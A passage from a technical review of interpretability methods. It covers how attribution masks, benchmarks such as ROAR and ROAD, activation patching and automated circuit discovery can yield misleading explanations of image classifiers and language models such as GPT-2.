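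Khakzar and colleagues tested ResNet-8, a small classifier, on CIFAR-10 images. They compared the full network, the network without its dead neurons (on average, about half of all neurons), and networks pruned further. Perturbations found with the full network marked the least important pixels, judging by how little accuracy fell after retraining. Removing only the dead neurons gave perturbations that marked contributing pixels, and further pruning improved them. Khakzar and colleagues conclude that this confirms Wagner and colleagues' defence, which they regard as equivalent to removing the dead neurons. They published the results as curves without numerical values, so the size of the improvement is hard to state.

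The most interesting comparison is between the full network and the one without dead neurons. Removing dead neurons doesn't change the gradient on the original image, so searches on the two networks that start from that image take the same first step. Any difference between the finished perturbations must come from neurons that switched on later, as the search changed the image by an amount a person would hardly see. This supports the mechanism behind the proposed remedy.

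This result is puzzling, though, because the plain gradient, which is the same for both networks, also did badly in ROAR. The search without dead neurons must therefore have ended up marking better pixels than its first step did, and the paper does not explain why. The result also comes from only one small network, which is weak evidence for an unexplained effect.

When Khakzar and colleagues used the gradient of the pruned network as the map, pruning 95% of the neurons gave worse ROAR results than moderate pruning, apparently because it removed neurons that mattered. They report this for gradients, but it probably holds for perturbations as well, because the two kinds of map scored about the same at the pruning level used to compare them.

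That similarity also limits the experiment's relevance to masks. If a network is linear around the image, the best change of length 0.1 is the gradient scaled to that length. A search confined to such small changes will often do little more than reproduce the gradient, which is why Khakzar and colleagues could recommend the gradient as a substitute that needs about a tenth of the computation. A mask search makes much larger changes and moves each pixel only towards the reference image, whereas the experiment's perturbations could brighten or darken any pixel.

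A poor ROAR result for the full network's perturbations doesn't contradict Ilyas and colleagues' finding that adversarial changes carry useful features. Their new networks learned from the patterns an attack had added, whereas ROAR deletes the original pixels where the attack made its changes. Those pixels needn't contain anything like the added pattern. For example, an attack could add a useful "cat" texture to a blank wall, but deleting the wall's original pixels wouldn't lower the retrained network's accuracy.

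### Benchmarks for pathway gradients

The 2021 paper reports more numbers, but for a different procedure. Its attribution map is the pathway gradient, the gradient of the frozen network at the original image. Khakzar and colleagues used 105 retraining sessions to test it with ROAR on CIFAR-10 and on Birdsnap, a set of bird photographs. The table gives the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of pixels removed, where lower is better.

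| Map | CIFAR-10 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.728 | 0.269 |
| Integrated gradients on pixels | 0.741 | 0.242 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.584 | 0.096 |
| Pathway gradient, neurons ranked by activation × gradient | 0.580 | 0.117 |
| Pathway gradient, neurons ranked by integrated gradients | 0.574 | 0.099 |
| The same, smoothed | 0.524 | 0.090 |

Khakzar and colleagues emphasise the gain from applying integrated gradients to neurons instead of pixels, which lowered the score from 0.741 to 0.574 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.242 to 0.099 on Birdsnap. But those two maps differ in several ways. The plain gradient is a cleaner comparison because it differs from the pathway gradient mainly in the restriction. Freezing the weak contributors lowered the gradient's score from 0.728 to 0.574 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.269 to 0.099 on Birdsnap.

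A second benchmark tested the maps on the original, unrestricted network. It deleted each map's least important pixels first and recorded how much the output changed, so a good map should score low. On ImageNet, the pathway gradient scored 0.010, integrated gradients on pixels 0.041 and Grad-CAM 0.009. The pathway gradient's low score partly addresses the concern that a map computed on a restricted network describes only that network. It shows that the pixels the map ranks low are also unimportant to the original network, at least when they are deleted first.

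These results are good evidence that pathways chosen by contribution can be used to find informative pixels. They don't show that such pathways are better than those from the pruning objective, because Khakzar and colleagues considered the latter senseless to use for attribution and left them out of the benchmark. The results also don't test the remedy, because taking a single gradient at the original image involves no search that could exploit the network.

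There is one direct link to masks. In a mask search, the rate at which the score changes with the mask value of pixel i is

(x_i − r_i) × (gradient of the score for pixel i)

When a search starts from the unedited photograph on a frozen network, the gradient in this formula is exactly the pathway gradient. The benchmark therefore suggests that the first step would point towards better pixels than it would on the full network. If the search takes 300 steps, as Fong and Vedaldi's does, the other 299 start from edited images, and nobody has measured how well the pathway gradient identifies pixels in those.

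The remedy would also have to outperform masks computed on the full network. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10 with several methods, including the fixed-area smooth masks of Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi. For integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, accuracy didn't fall until the test had removed 70% of the pixels. The smooth masks matched Grad-CAM and were among the best methods. Since the unsmoothed pathway gradient also roughly matched Grad-CAM, an ordinary constrained mask on the full network may already do about as well as a restricted gradient, though the two papers' figures aren't directly comparable.

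### Tiny subsets that generalise

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, give reasons to doubt the assumption, made so far in this report, that a scattered, meaningless-looking mask is probably a failure. They look for a sufficient input subset, a minimal set of pixels that keeps the network's confidence above a threshold when the average colour replaces all other pixels. For CIFAR-10, they delete pixels one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal lowers the confidence least. This amounts to a preservation search with all-or-nothing mask values and no smoothness requirement.

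Carter and colleagues kept 5% of each picture, about 51 of its 1,024 pixels. Four people classified such subsets correctly 19.2% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing. The networks classified them easily, with slightly more confidence than they had on the full pictures. Carter and colleagues then trained new networks on only the subsets. The table gives the results for ResNet18.

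| Pixels shown | Original network | New network trained on such pictures |
|---|---|---|
| All | 95.17% | |
| 5% chosen by the search | 94.76% | 94.96% |
| 5% chosen at random | 10.08% | 51.27% |

On ImageNet, networks trained on 10% of the pixels reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with about 77% for a network trained on whole images. The chosen pixels often lay outside the object, such as along the plate and table for a pizza or in the sky for a traffic light. Carter and colleagues conclude that the subsets are real statistical patterns in the data, and that networks learn them because these patterns predict the label.

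If they are right, a restriction that removes every speckled mask also removes some true explanations. The argument is strongest where the pixels correspond to something nameable, such as the bamboo around a giant panda.

For the 5% subsets, I think the retraining result is weaker than it looks.

The first network also determines which pixels are kept in the test pictures, so the selection itself can reveal that network's output. Suppose every picture is pure noise, with each pixel set to +1 or −1 by coin toss, and a network outputs "cat" or "dog" according to the sign of a weighted sum of the pixels. If we keep only the pixels that push the sum toward the network's output, the kept pixels have the same signs as their weights in every "cat" picture and the opposite signs in every "dog" picture. A new network can then reproduce the first network's outputs on new subsets just by learning the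 signs of the weights, even though the pictures are only noise.

On real photographs, a code of this kind would make the new network about as accurate as the old one, and it was. But the same would happen if the subsets contained all the evidence the first network used, so we can't tell from the accuracy which explanation is right. Other networks, already trained on full pictures, classified one ResNet18's subsets correctly only 25.8% to 29.2% of the time. Carter and colleagues infer that different networks rely on different signals. But those other networks had never trained on pictures that were 95% blank, so unfamiliar inputs may explain part of the failure. One could train a new network on subsets chosen by one network and test it on subsets chosen by another. If it still did well, the signal would more likely be in the photographs.

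### Information in the shape of the hole

ROAR has a related problem, because the shape of the deleted area can reveal the class. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that classifies whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, and ROAR deletes it. The retrained network can then classify the image from the position of the hole, so accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score.

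They separate the two sources of information with an identity. Write C for the class, M for the mask and x′ for the edited image, and let I stand for mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side limits the accuracy that retraining can reach. The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining pixels once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. The second is the class information in the mask alone. The third is the class information that the mask adds to the edited image. If a flat colour fills the holes, the mask can be read off the image, so the third term is zero and does not offset the second.

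The masks can leak a lot of information about a picture's class. Rong and colleagues trained a network on only the masks, and for one attribution method it classified CIFAR-10 with almost 80% accuracy, compared to 85% with full pictures.

Their solution is to make the holes hard to see by replacing each deleted pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, plus a little noise. Each of the four direct neighbours has a weight of 1/6, and each of the four diagonal ones has a weight of 1/12. If the direct neighbours have brightness 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the new value before noise is 4 × 0.6/6 + 4 × 0.3/12 = 0.5. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, the method solves for all the missing values together.

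The new fill made the test more consistent. A good map should do well whether the test deletes the most important or the least important pixels first. The rankings of eight attribution methods under these two orders had a correlation of −0.01 with a flat fill and retraining, and 0.61 with the new fill. Retraining also now made little difference, since the rankings with and without it had correlations of 0.84 and 0.94. Rong and colleagues therefore drop retraining and call the resulting test ROAD (remove and debias), which needs about 1% of ROAR's computing time.

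Without retraining, ROAD is less able to detect adversarial solutions. In the coin-toss picture, replacing the lucky pixels with local averages would still lower the original network's score, so the map would again look good. This is less of a problem in real photographs, where neighbouring pixels resemble each other and the fill restores much of what an isolated pixel contributed. ROAD should therefore penalise maps made of scattered dots, but an exploit that covers a larger patch could still pass.

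A leak keeps accuracy high in tests that delete the important pixels, such as ROAR, and so makes the map look worse than it is. It makes the subset look better in tests that keep those pixels, as Carter and colleagues did. Khakzar and colleagues used a constant fill in their ROAR tests, so a leak may have hidden part of the benefit of the pathways.

### The advantage of blurred maps

Another bias works in the opposite direction. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023, revised for a 2026 workshop) show that ROAR favours blurry maps whether or not they describe the network. On a dataset of bird photographs, they compared two deletions that use no information about the network. Retrained accuracy was 71.0% after removing half of the pixels at random, but 28.2% after removing one random rectangle of the same area. Scattered holes leave enough neighbouring pixels to fill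 in the picture, while a large hole can remove the whole bird.

They then blurred existing attribution maps with a filter that had no access to the image or the network, so the blurring couldn't add information about the network. Yet it improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, which covered three datasets, nine maps and three levels of deletion. It also improved the ROAD result in 78 of 81, so ROAD didn't solve the problem. Across unblurred maps, a straight-line fit on roughness alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and the level of deletion.

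A small example in the paper shows how a map can score better while carrying less information about the network. Suppose a picture has two pixels, each black or white by coin toss, and the first determines the label. If an explainer correctly reports that a network relies on the second pixel, deleting that pixel leaves the label fully predictable from the first. A map that always marks the first pixel, whatever the network does, gets a better score because deleting that pixel removes all information about the label.

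This makes the pruned-network experiment harder to interpret. Khakzar and colleagues observed that the gradient of the unpruned network highlights many background areas, and that pruning concentrates it. Perturbations probably change in the same way. Some of the improvement in ROAR could then come from the map's shape, even if the search on the pruned network exploited it just as much. Measuring each map's roughness, as Song and colleagues recommend, or blurring all the maps equally before comparing them would have helped to show whether this happened.

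The bias toward smooth maps is somewhat less of a problem for the pathway gradients, which matched Grad-CAM's maps despite being grainier. But smoothing improved their score on CIFAR-10 from 0.574 to 0.524, and that gain is not evidence that they explain the network better. The strong result for smooth masks has the same weakness. The 2021 paper that reported it suggested this too, and found that its own maps matched the masks after smoothing.

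Researchers haven't agreed on a replacement. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) proposes a version of ROAR that doesn't depend on the coordinates used to describe an image. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses ROAD on ImageNet, deleting pixels from both ends of the ranking and reporting the gap between the two results. It also measures how well the maps match the objects. The gap is a sensible summary, but Song and colleagues' results suggest that blur could still affect it. Scoring maps by how well they match the objects penalises a correct map when the network relies on the background.

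No study since 2021 appears to have run a mask search on a pathway chosen by neuron contribution, although a longer literature search might find one. The amount of computation required is at most a partial explanation, because the network can be tiny and the 2021 comparison of smooth masks had already required a similar amount on CIFAR-10. ROAR needs a mask for every image, so at 300 steps per mask, the 60,000 images of CIFAR-10 would take 18 million passes through the network for each setting. A pathway gradient needs far fewer passes, with two backward passes per image if activation × gradient ranks the neurons and about 50 if integrated gradients rank them.

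## Optimised interventions and sparse circuits in language models

Researchers run similar searches inside language models. They replace some of a model's internal activations, rather than masking its input, and look for a replacement that changes its answer. The search can succeed by using parts of the model that had no role in the original answer, so its result can mislead in the same way as an adversarial mask.

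A language model predicts the next word of a text. Most are transformers, which consist mainly of attention heads and feed-forward layers. Attention heads move information between words, and feed-forward layers process the activations at each word separately. The residual stream is the running total of these parts' outputs.

### Activation patching

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. In an example from *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023), the researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activation of one component. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that component's activation with the stored one. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably helps to recall where landmarks are. The stored activation has the same role as a reference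 image, but it comes from a real input.

A component can hold many features at once, so researchers also patch a single direction within it. Write a and b for the component's activations on the two inputs, each a list of numbers, and v for a direction of length 1. The patched activation is

b + (v·a − v·b)·v

This patch sets b's component along v to that of a and leaves the rest of b unchanged. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find a direction along which patching changes the model's answer as intended. Its objective, like that of a mask search, depends only on the model's output.

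### A direction with two unrelated parts

A patch along v works only if the two inputs have different values along v and changing the activation along v can change the output. A direction that encodes a feature the model uses meets both conditions, but Makelov and colleagues show that v can also meet them by combining two unrelated directions. One is a disconnected direction, which varies with the input but doesn't affect any later part of the model. The other is a dormant direction, which hardly varies between normal inputs, although changing it would affect the output.

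Suppose an activation has two coordinates, the first disconnected and the second dormant, and two inputs give (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Patching either coordinate alone has no effect, because the output ignores the first and the second is zero in both runs. Along the diagonal v = (1, 1)/√2, however, the two activations have components −1/√2 and 1/√2, so patching this component from (−1, 0) into (1, 0) subtracts (1, 1) and gives (0, −1). The output changes because the difference in the disconnected coordinate has shifted the dormant one.

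The strongest misleading direction combines the disconnected and dormant directions in equal parts. If α is the angle between v and the disconnected direction, the shift along the dormant direction is proportional to cos α · sin α, which is largest at 45 degrees.

### Experiments on GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for such directions in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Kevin Wang and co-authors had already traced how the model does this. Four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use that signal to copy the other name. The feed-forward block in layer 8 sits between the two groups and seemed to contribute almost nothing.

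They ran DAS on that feed-forward layer and on the residual stream just after layer 8, patching between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. They then tested the directions on sentences with new names, objects, places and wording. Without patching, the model's score for "Mary" exceeds its score for "John" by about 3.5 on average. The table shows how much each patch reduced this lead and how often it changed the model's answer to the wrong name. A reduction above 100% means the wrong name scored higher on average.

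| What the patch replaces | Reduction in the lead | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Optimised direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Only its disconnected part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Optimised direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the name-copying heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

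Replacing the entire feed-forward layer slightly helped the model, but replacing one direction within it removed almost half of the lead. Most of that effect disappeared without the direction's disconnected part, which can't affect the output by itself. The layer has 3,072 activations but only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions available to the search are disconnected.

The direction in the residual stream passed the same tests. Its cosine similarity with the direction to which the name-copying heads are most sensitive was about 0.78, compared with roughly 0.03 for random directions. The researchers had computed the heads' direction from the heads themselves, without DAS.

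In a further control, Makelov and colleagues replaced the feed-forward layer's weights with random ones and ran DAS on the resulting activations. They measured how the patch changed the random layer's output, then added that change to the real layer's output. This reduced the lead even more than the direction from the real layer did. DAS had therefore found an effective direction in a layer that had learned nothing about names. The "limousine" test on photographs likewise ran a search where there was nothing to find. Makelov and colleagues expect a misleading direction in almost any feed-forward layer that lies between two components communicating through the residual stream.

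Makelov and colleagues found a stronger version of the effect when patching facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching a single direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but this stopped working without the direction's disconnected part, and patching the whole layer had a negligible effect. This helps explain why ROME, a method that edits a fact by making a small change to one layer's weights, works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact, as Peter Hase and co-authors had found. In layers 20 to 35, Makelov and colleagues show, an edit of this kind is nearly equivalent to an intervention on one direction, and that intervention has almost no effect without its disconnected part. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the fact was stored in the edited layer.

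### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". Several of them had developed DAS, and they regard these directions as discoveries about the network. Their main argument uses a toy network from the original paper, which turns an input x into three hidden values and an output:

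h = (x, 0, x), y = 2·h2 + h3

The output always equals x. h1 is disconnected, h2 is dormant, and h3 carries the signal. Suppose x = 1 and the patch comes from a run with x = 5. Patching h3 gives h = (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Patching along the diagonal between h1 and h2 gives h = (3, 2, 1) and the same output, since 2·2 + 1 = 5. Makelov and colleagues consider only the h3 patch faithful.

Wu and colleagues test the h3 direction, (0, 0, 1), by removing its disconnected part. A change is disconnected if it leaves 2·h2 + h3 the same, such as lowering h2 by 1 and raising h3 by 2. The direction splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with only the remainder raises the output from 1 to 1.8, while patching with the full direction raises it to 5. The test therefore classes the direction as an illusion, although everyone considers it faithful.

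This result depends on the length of the remainder, which Wu and colleagues leave shorter than 1. The original experiments rescaled it to length 1, as the patching formula requires. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger, but in this example it removes the loss. The patch then adds (0, 1.6, 0.8) to (1, 0, 1), and the output is 2·1.6 + 1.8 = 5. But the misleading diagonal has the same remainder after rescaling, so it passes too. The toy network has only one output, so all directions that affect it have the same rescaled remainder, and the test can't tell them apart. The test is more informative for a layer with 768 outputs.

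Wu and colleagues' broader point doesn't depend on this calculation. Natural activations also vary along disconnected directions, because nothing in training prevents it, so a faithful direction may well have a disconnected part. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge some of the difficulty. Describing the toy network with rotated axes makes the diagonal the direction that carries the signal. The feed-forward layer in GPT-2 could also contain two real signals that normally cancel, which would explain why replacing the whole layer has no effect. They think such cancellation is unlikely to occur in every such layer.

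The two groups also disagree about the measurements. Wu and colleagues regard changing 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything, since DAS reached around 85% in their own study of another model. They point out that the lead can halve without visibly changing behaviour, for instance if the probability of the right name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%. But several components share the position signal in GPT-2, so one component could matter without changing the answer on its own. Three components with effects of 46.7% each would reverse the average lead if their effects added up.

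Their criticism of the experiment on facts is stronger. Each direction in that experiment came from a single pair of facts, so the search may have found a way to make the model output "Rome" without finding anything about how the model stores locations. The experiment on names avoided this problem by testing on new sentences.

When Wu and colleagues repeated the search on names, they changed 70% of answers by intervening on the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% by intervening on the feed-forward layer. Both groups therefore agree on where the model represents the order of the names. They disagree partly about whether an effect that exists only under intervention should be called an "illusion". The random-weight control matters in either case, because if the search does at least as well on a layer with random weights, its success on the trained layer can't show that the layer learned the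 feature.

### Activations that never occur naturally

Masked images often lie outside the training data, and patched activations can also be unlike anything the model normally produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) examines when this divergence matters.

Patching can create an unnatural activation even if each of the activation's coordinates has an ordinary value. Suppose the natural activations for some class fill a disc of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that exhaustive patching eventually produces such unnatural activations for almost every shape except a box aligned with the axes. They also measured three common kinds of intervention on language models,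 including a version of DAS. In each, the patched activations differed more from natural activations than natural activations differed from one another.

They don't think this always invalidates an explanation. A departure is harmless if it lies in directions that later computation ignores, or if, say, later layers use only the sign of a value and the patch changes its size. Whether it is harmless also depends on the claim. A change that cancels out in a layer's total output is harmless to a claim about the whole layer, but not to one about the layer's individual weights.

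The harmful departures activate hidden pathways, meaning neurons, directions or circuits that are inactive on natural inputs. In one example, a small ReLU network gives a positive score to inputs of class A and zero to inputs of class B. Adding the average difference between the classes to a B activation makes the score positive, which seems to confirm that the network uses this difference. But for one of the two B inputs, the whole score of 0.5 comes from a neuron that was inactive on every natural input of both classes. This is the same mechanism as the edge detector in the two-pixel network.

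Grant and colleagues then move the patched activation to the nearest weighted average of natural class-A activations. The neuron switches off and the score is no longer positive. They take this to confirm that the effect came from leaving the natural range. But the nearest average is the midpoint of the two class-A activations, and the network also gives that midpoint a score of zero. Averages of natural activations can be unnatural, so this correction may also remove real evidence for the class.

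A hidden pathway can have effects that the experiment doesn't reveal. In a version of the example with a third class and a signal from the surrounding context, the patch seems to work as intended while the signal is below 0.75. Above that level, the network switches to the third class, whereas on natural inputs it switches only when the signal exceeds 1. A patch tested in one context may therefore cause a different error in another, and nobody can test every context.

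The proposed correction adds a penalty to the search for a direction. For each patch, the penalty grows with the distance between the patched activation and a target, which is the average of natural activations that already have the feature values the patch should produce. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought the patched activations closer to natural ones and preserved the accuracy of the patches. In a synthetic task with ten classes, training on the penalty alone reduced a measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy above 99% in both cases. The resulting directions also transferred better to classes not used in the search.

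The toy network shows why a target is better than a general preference for natural activations. Natural activations there have the form (x, 0, x). The misleading patch, (3, 2, 1), is 2.4 from the nearest of these, while the h3 patch, (1, 0, 5), is 2.8 away, so a rule that only rewarded closeness to natural activations would choose the misleading patch. The target is (5, 0, 5), which is 4.9 from the misleading patch and 4 from the h3 patch, so the penalty favours the h3 patch. The best direction under the penalty is (1, 0, 1)/√2, which reaches the target exactly. This direction includes the disconnected h1, as Wu and colleagues would expect.

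Grant and colleagues concede that hidden pathways may still be active even when departures are smaller, and that their penalty also discourages harmless departures. The targets depend on the researcher's hypothesis about which features the model represents, so a wrong hypothesis would make them wrong.

### Circuits and scrambled weights

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that reproduces some behaviour. It is the counterpart of a critical pathway, although researchers usually look for one circuit per task instead of one pathway per input. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of finding circuits automatically.

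Their own method, ACDC, works backwards from the output. It replaces the signal along one connection with its value from an altered prompt, such as one with different names. ACDC permanently removes the connection if the model's predictions barely change, then moves on to the next. On a task where GPT-2 Small completes a year with a later one, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which researchers had already found by hand. The other two methods are closer to those used for image networks. One learns a mask over the components by gradient descent, with a penalty for each component it keeps. The other ranks attention heads by a gradient-based score and keeps the highest-scoring ones.

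To check whether these methods find circuits that don't exist, Conmy and colleagues scrambled the weights of a small transformer. The original could continue repeated patterns, for example completing "Durs" with "ley" after an earlier "Dursley". Scrambling destroyed this ability but preserved general properties such as the average size of the activations. They then used each method to search the scrambled model for a circuit that matched the original model's predictions.

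All three methods matched those predictions much better when searching the trained model, so they detect something the model learned in training. But the learned masks and the gradient ranking also improved the match in the scrambled model when they set the removed parts to zero. The learned masks still did so to some extent when activations from altered prompts were used instead of zeros. Conmy and colleagues conclude that these two methods are somewhat more likely than the third to find circuits that don't exist.

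This control scrambles the weights and then tests whether the search can still produce the original behaviour without the mechanism. It is stricter than the random-weight test that Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi ran on their image masks, because an adversarial mask would also pass that test. A similar test for critical pathways would scramble an image classifier's weights and look for a sparse pathway that restores its original answer.

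The choice of replacement also matters, as it does with reference images. On a task of completing a program's documentation, ACDC found 98 connections when it used activations from altered prompts. With zeros and the same threshold, it found 177, and the larger circuit matched the model's predictions far less well. On two tiny transformers built to run known programs, however, ACDC recovered the circuits perfectly with zeros and did poorly with altered inputs.

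All three methods also fail on a simple circuit in which either of two inputs is enough:

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2)

When both inputs are 1, the neuron is dead and the output is 1. Removing one input doesn't change the output, so ACDC discards it and then has to keep the other. The learned mask also finds only one of the two inputs, plus several irrelevant parts. The gradient ranking finds neither, since a dead neuron passes no gradient. The saturation test with two image patches poses the same problem.

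The example is another case of inhibition that restricting the network would hide. With the dead neuron held at zero, the output stays at 1 even after both inputs are removed.

### Training models with sparse weights

Researchers can train a model to be sparse instead of searching for a sparse circuit in a dense one. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes transformers in which training forces most weights to zero. Pruning these models gave circuits about 16 times smaller than pruning dense models that predicted text about equally well. Removing only the circuit from the model severely reduced performance on the task.

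Removing the circuit is a useful check because a circuit that works only through newly activated parts would fail it, as neuron v did in the four-neuron network. But the check doesn't show that a circuit is unique or complete. If either of two components is enough on its own, removing one has no effect, even though both may be active.

A sparse network has fewer connections for a search to exploit, so sparse training may make adversarial solutions less common. Like adversarial training, it has the disadvantage of producing a different model. To connect the sparse model to an existing dense one, the researchers trained it together with "bridges", linear maps that translate between the two models' activations. They trained the bridges so that a mixture of sparse and dense layers still predicts text well. This makes the sparse model more relevant to the dense one, but good predictions from the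 mixture don't prove that the two models compute them in the same way.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, which is not true of the dense models it used for comparison. The same weight can belong to many circuits and contribute differently to each, so a circuit for one task doesn't show what its weights do in general.

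A model may also have more than one correct explanation. Grant and colleagues cite Sutter and co-authors (2025), who argue that, under certain assumptions, a flexible enough matching method can match any proposed algorithm to a network. DAS limits this flexibility by allowing only linear directions, much as smoothness limits an image mask. The random feed-forward layer shows that linear directions can still be too flexible.

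### Where the parallel with image masks breaks

GPT-2's feed-forward layers use GELU, so they have no fixed set of dead neurons to exclude from a pathway. Dormant directions also differ from dead neurons, because a neuron is dead on one input, while a direction is dormant if activations barely vary along it across many inputs. A dormant direction can combine hundreds of active neurons whose changes cancel. Removing inactive neurons would not block such a direction, and capping each neuron at its original activation might block only part of it. A closer counterpart to the 2021 suggestion would prevent activations from moving along dormant directions. Researchers would have to estimate those directions from many inputs, so the restriction would no longer be specific to one input.

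For ReLU networks, Grant and colleagues suggest checking which neurons an intervention switches on, a check similar to the rule Wagner and colleagues used for image masks. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching the residual stream, because all earlier computation at any given word has to pass through it. A signal can bypass a feed-forward layer, so a patch there can add a new route alongside the one the model uses.

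This remedy doesn't transfer to image masks. All the information in a photograph already passes through its pixels, yet mask searches on pixels still produce adversarial solutions. The success in the residual stream probably also depends on the search having little freedom. DAS fitted one direction of 768 numbers to several hundred pairs of sentences, and the researchers tested it on new pairs. A free mask has about 50,000 values fitted to a single picture, so it can't be tested on new ones.
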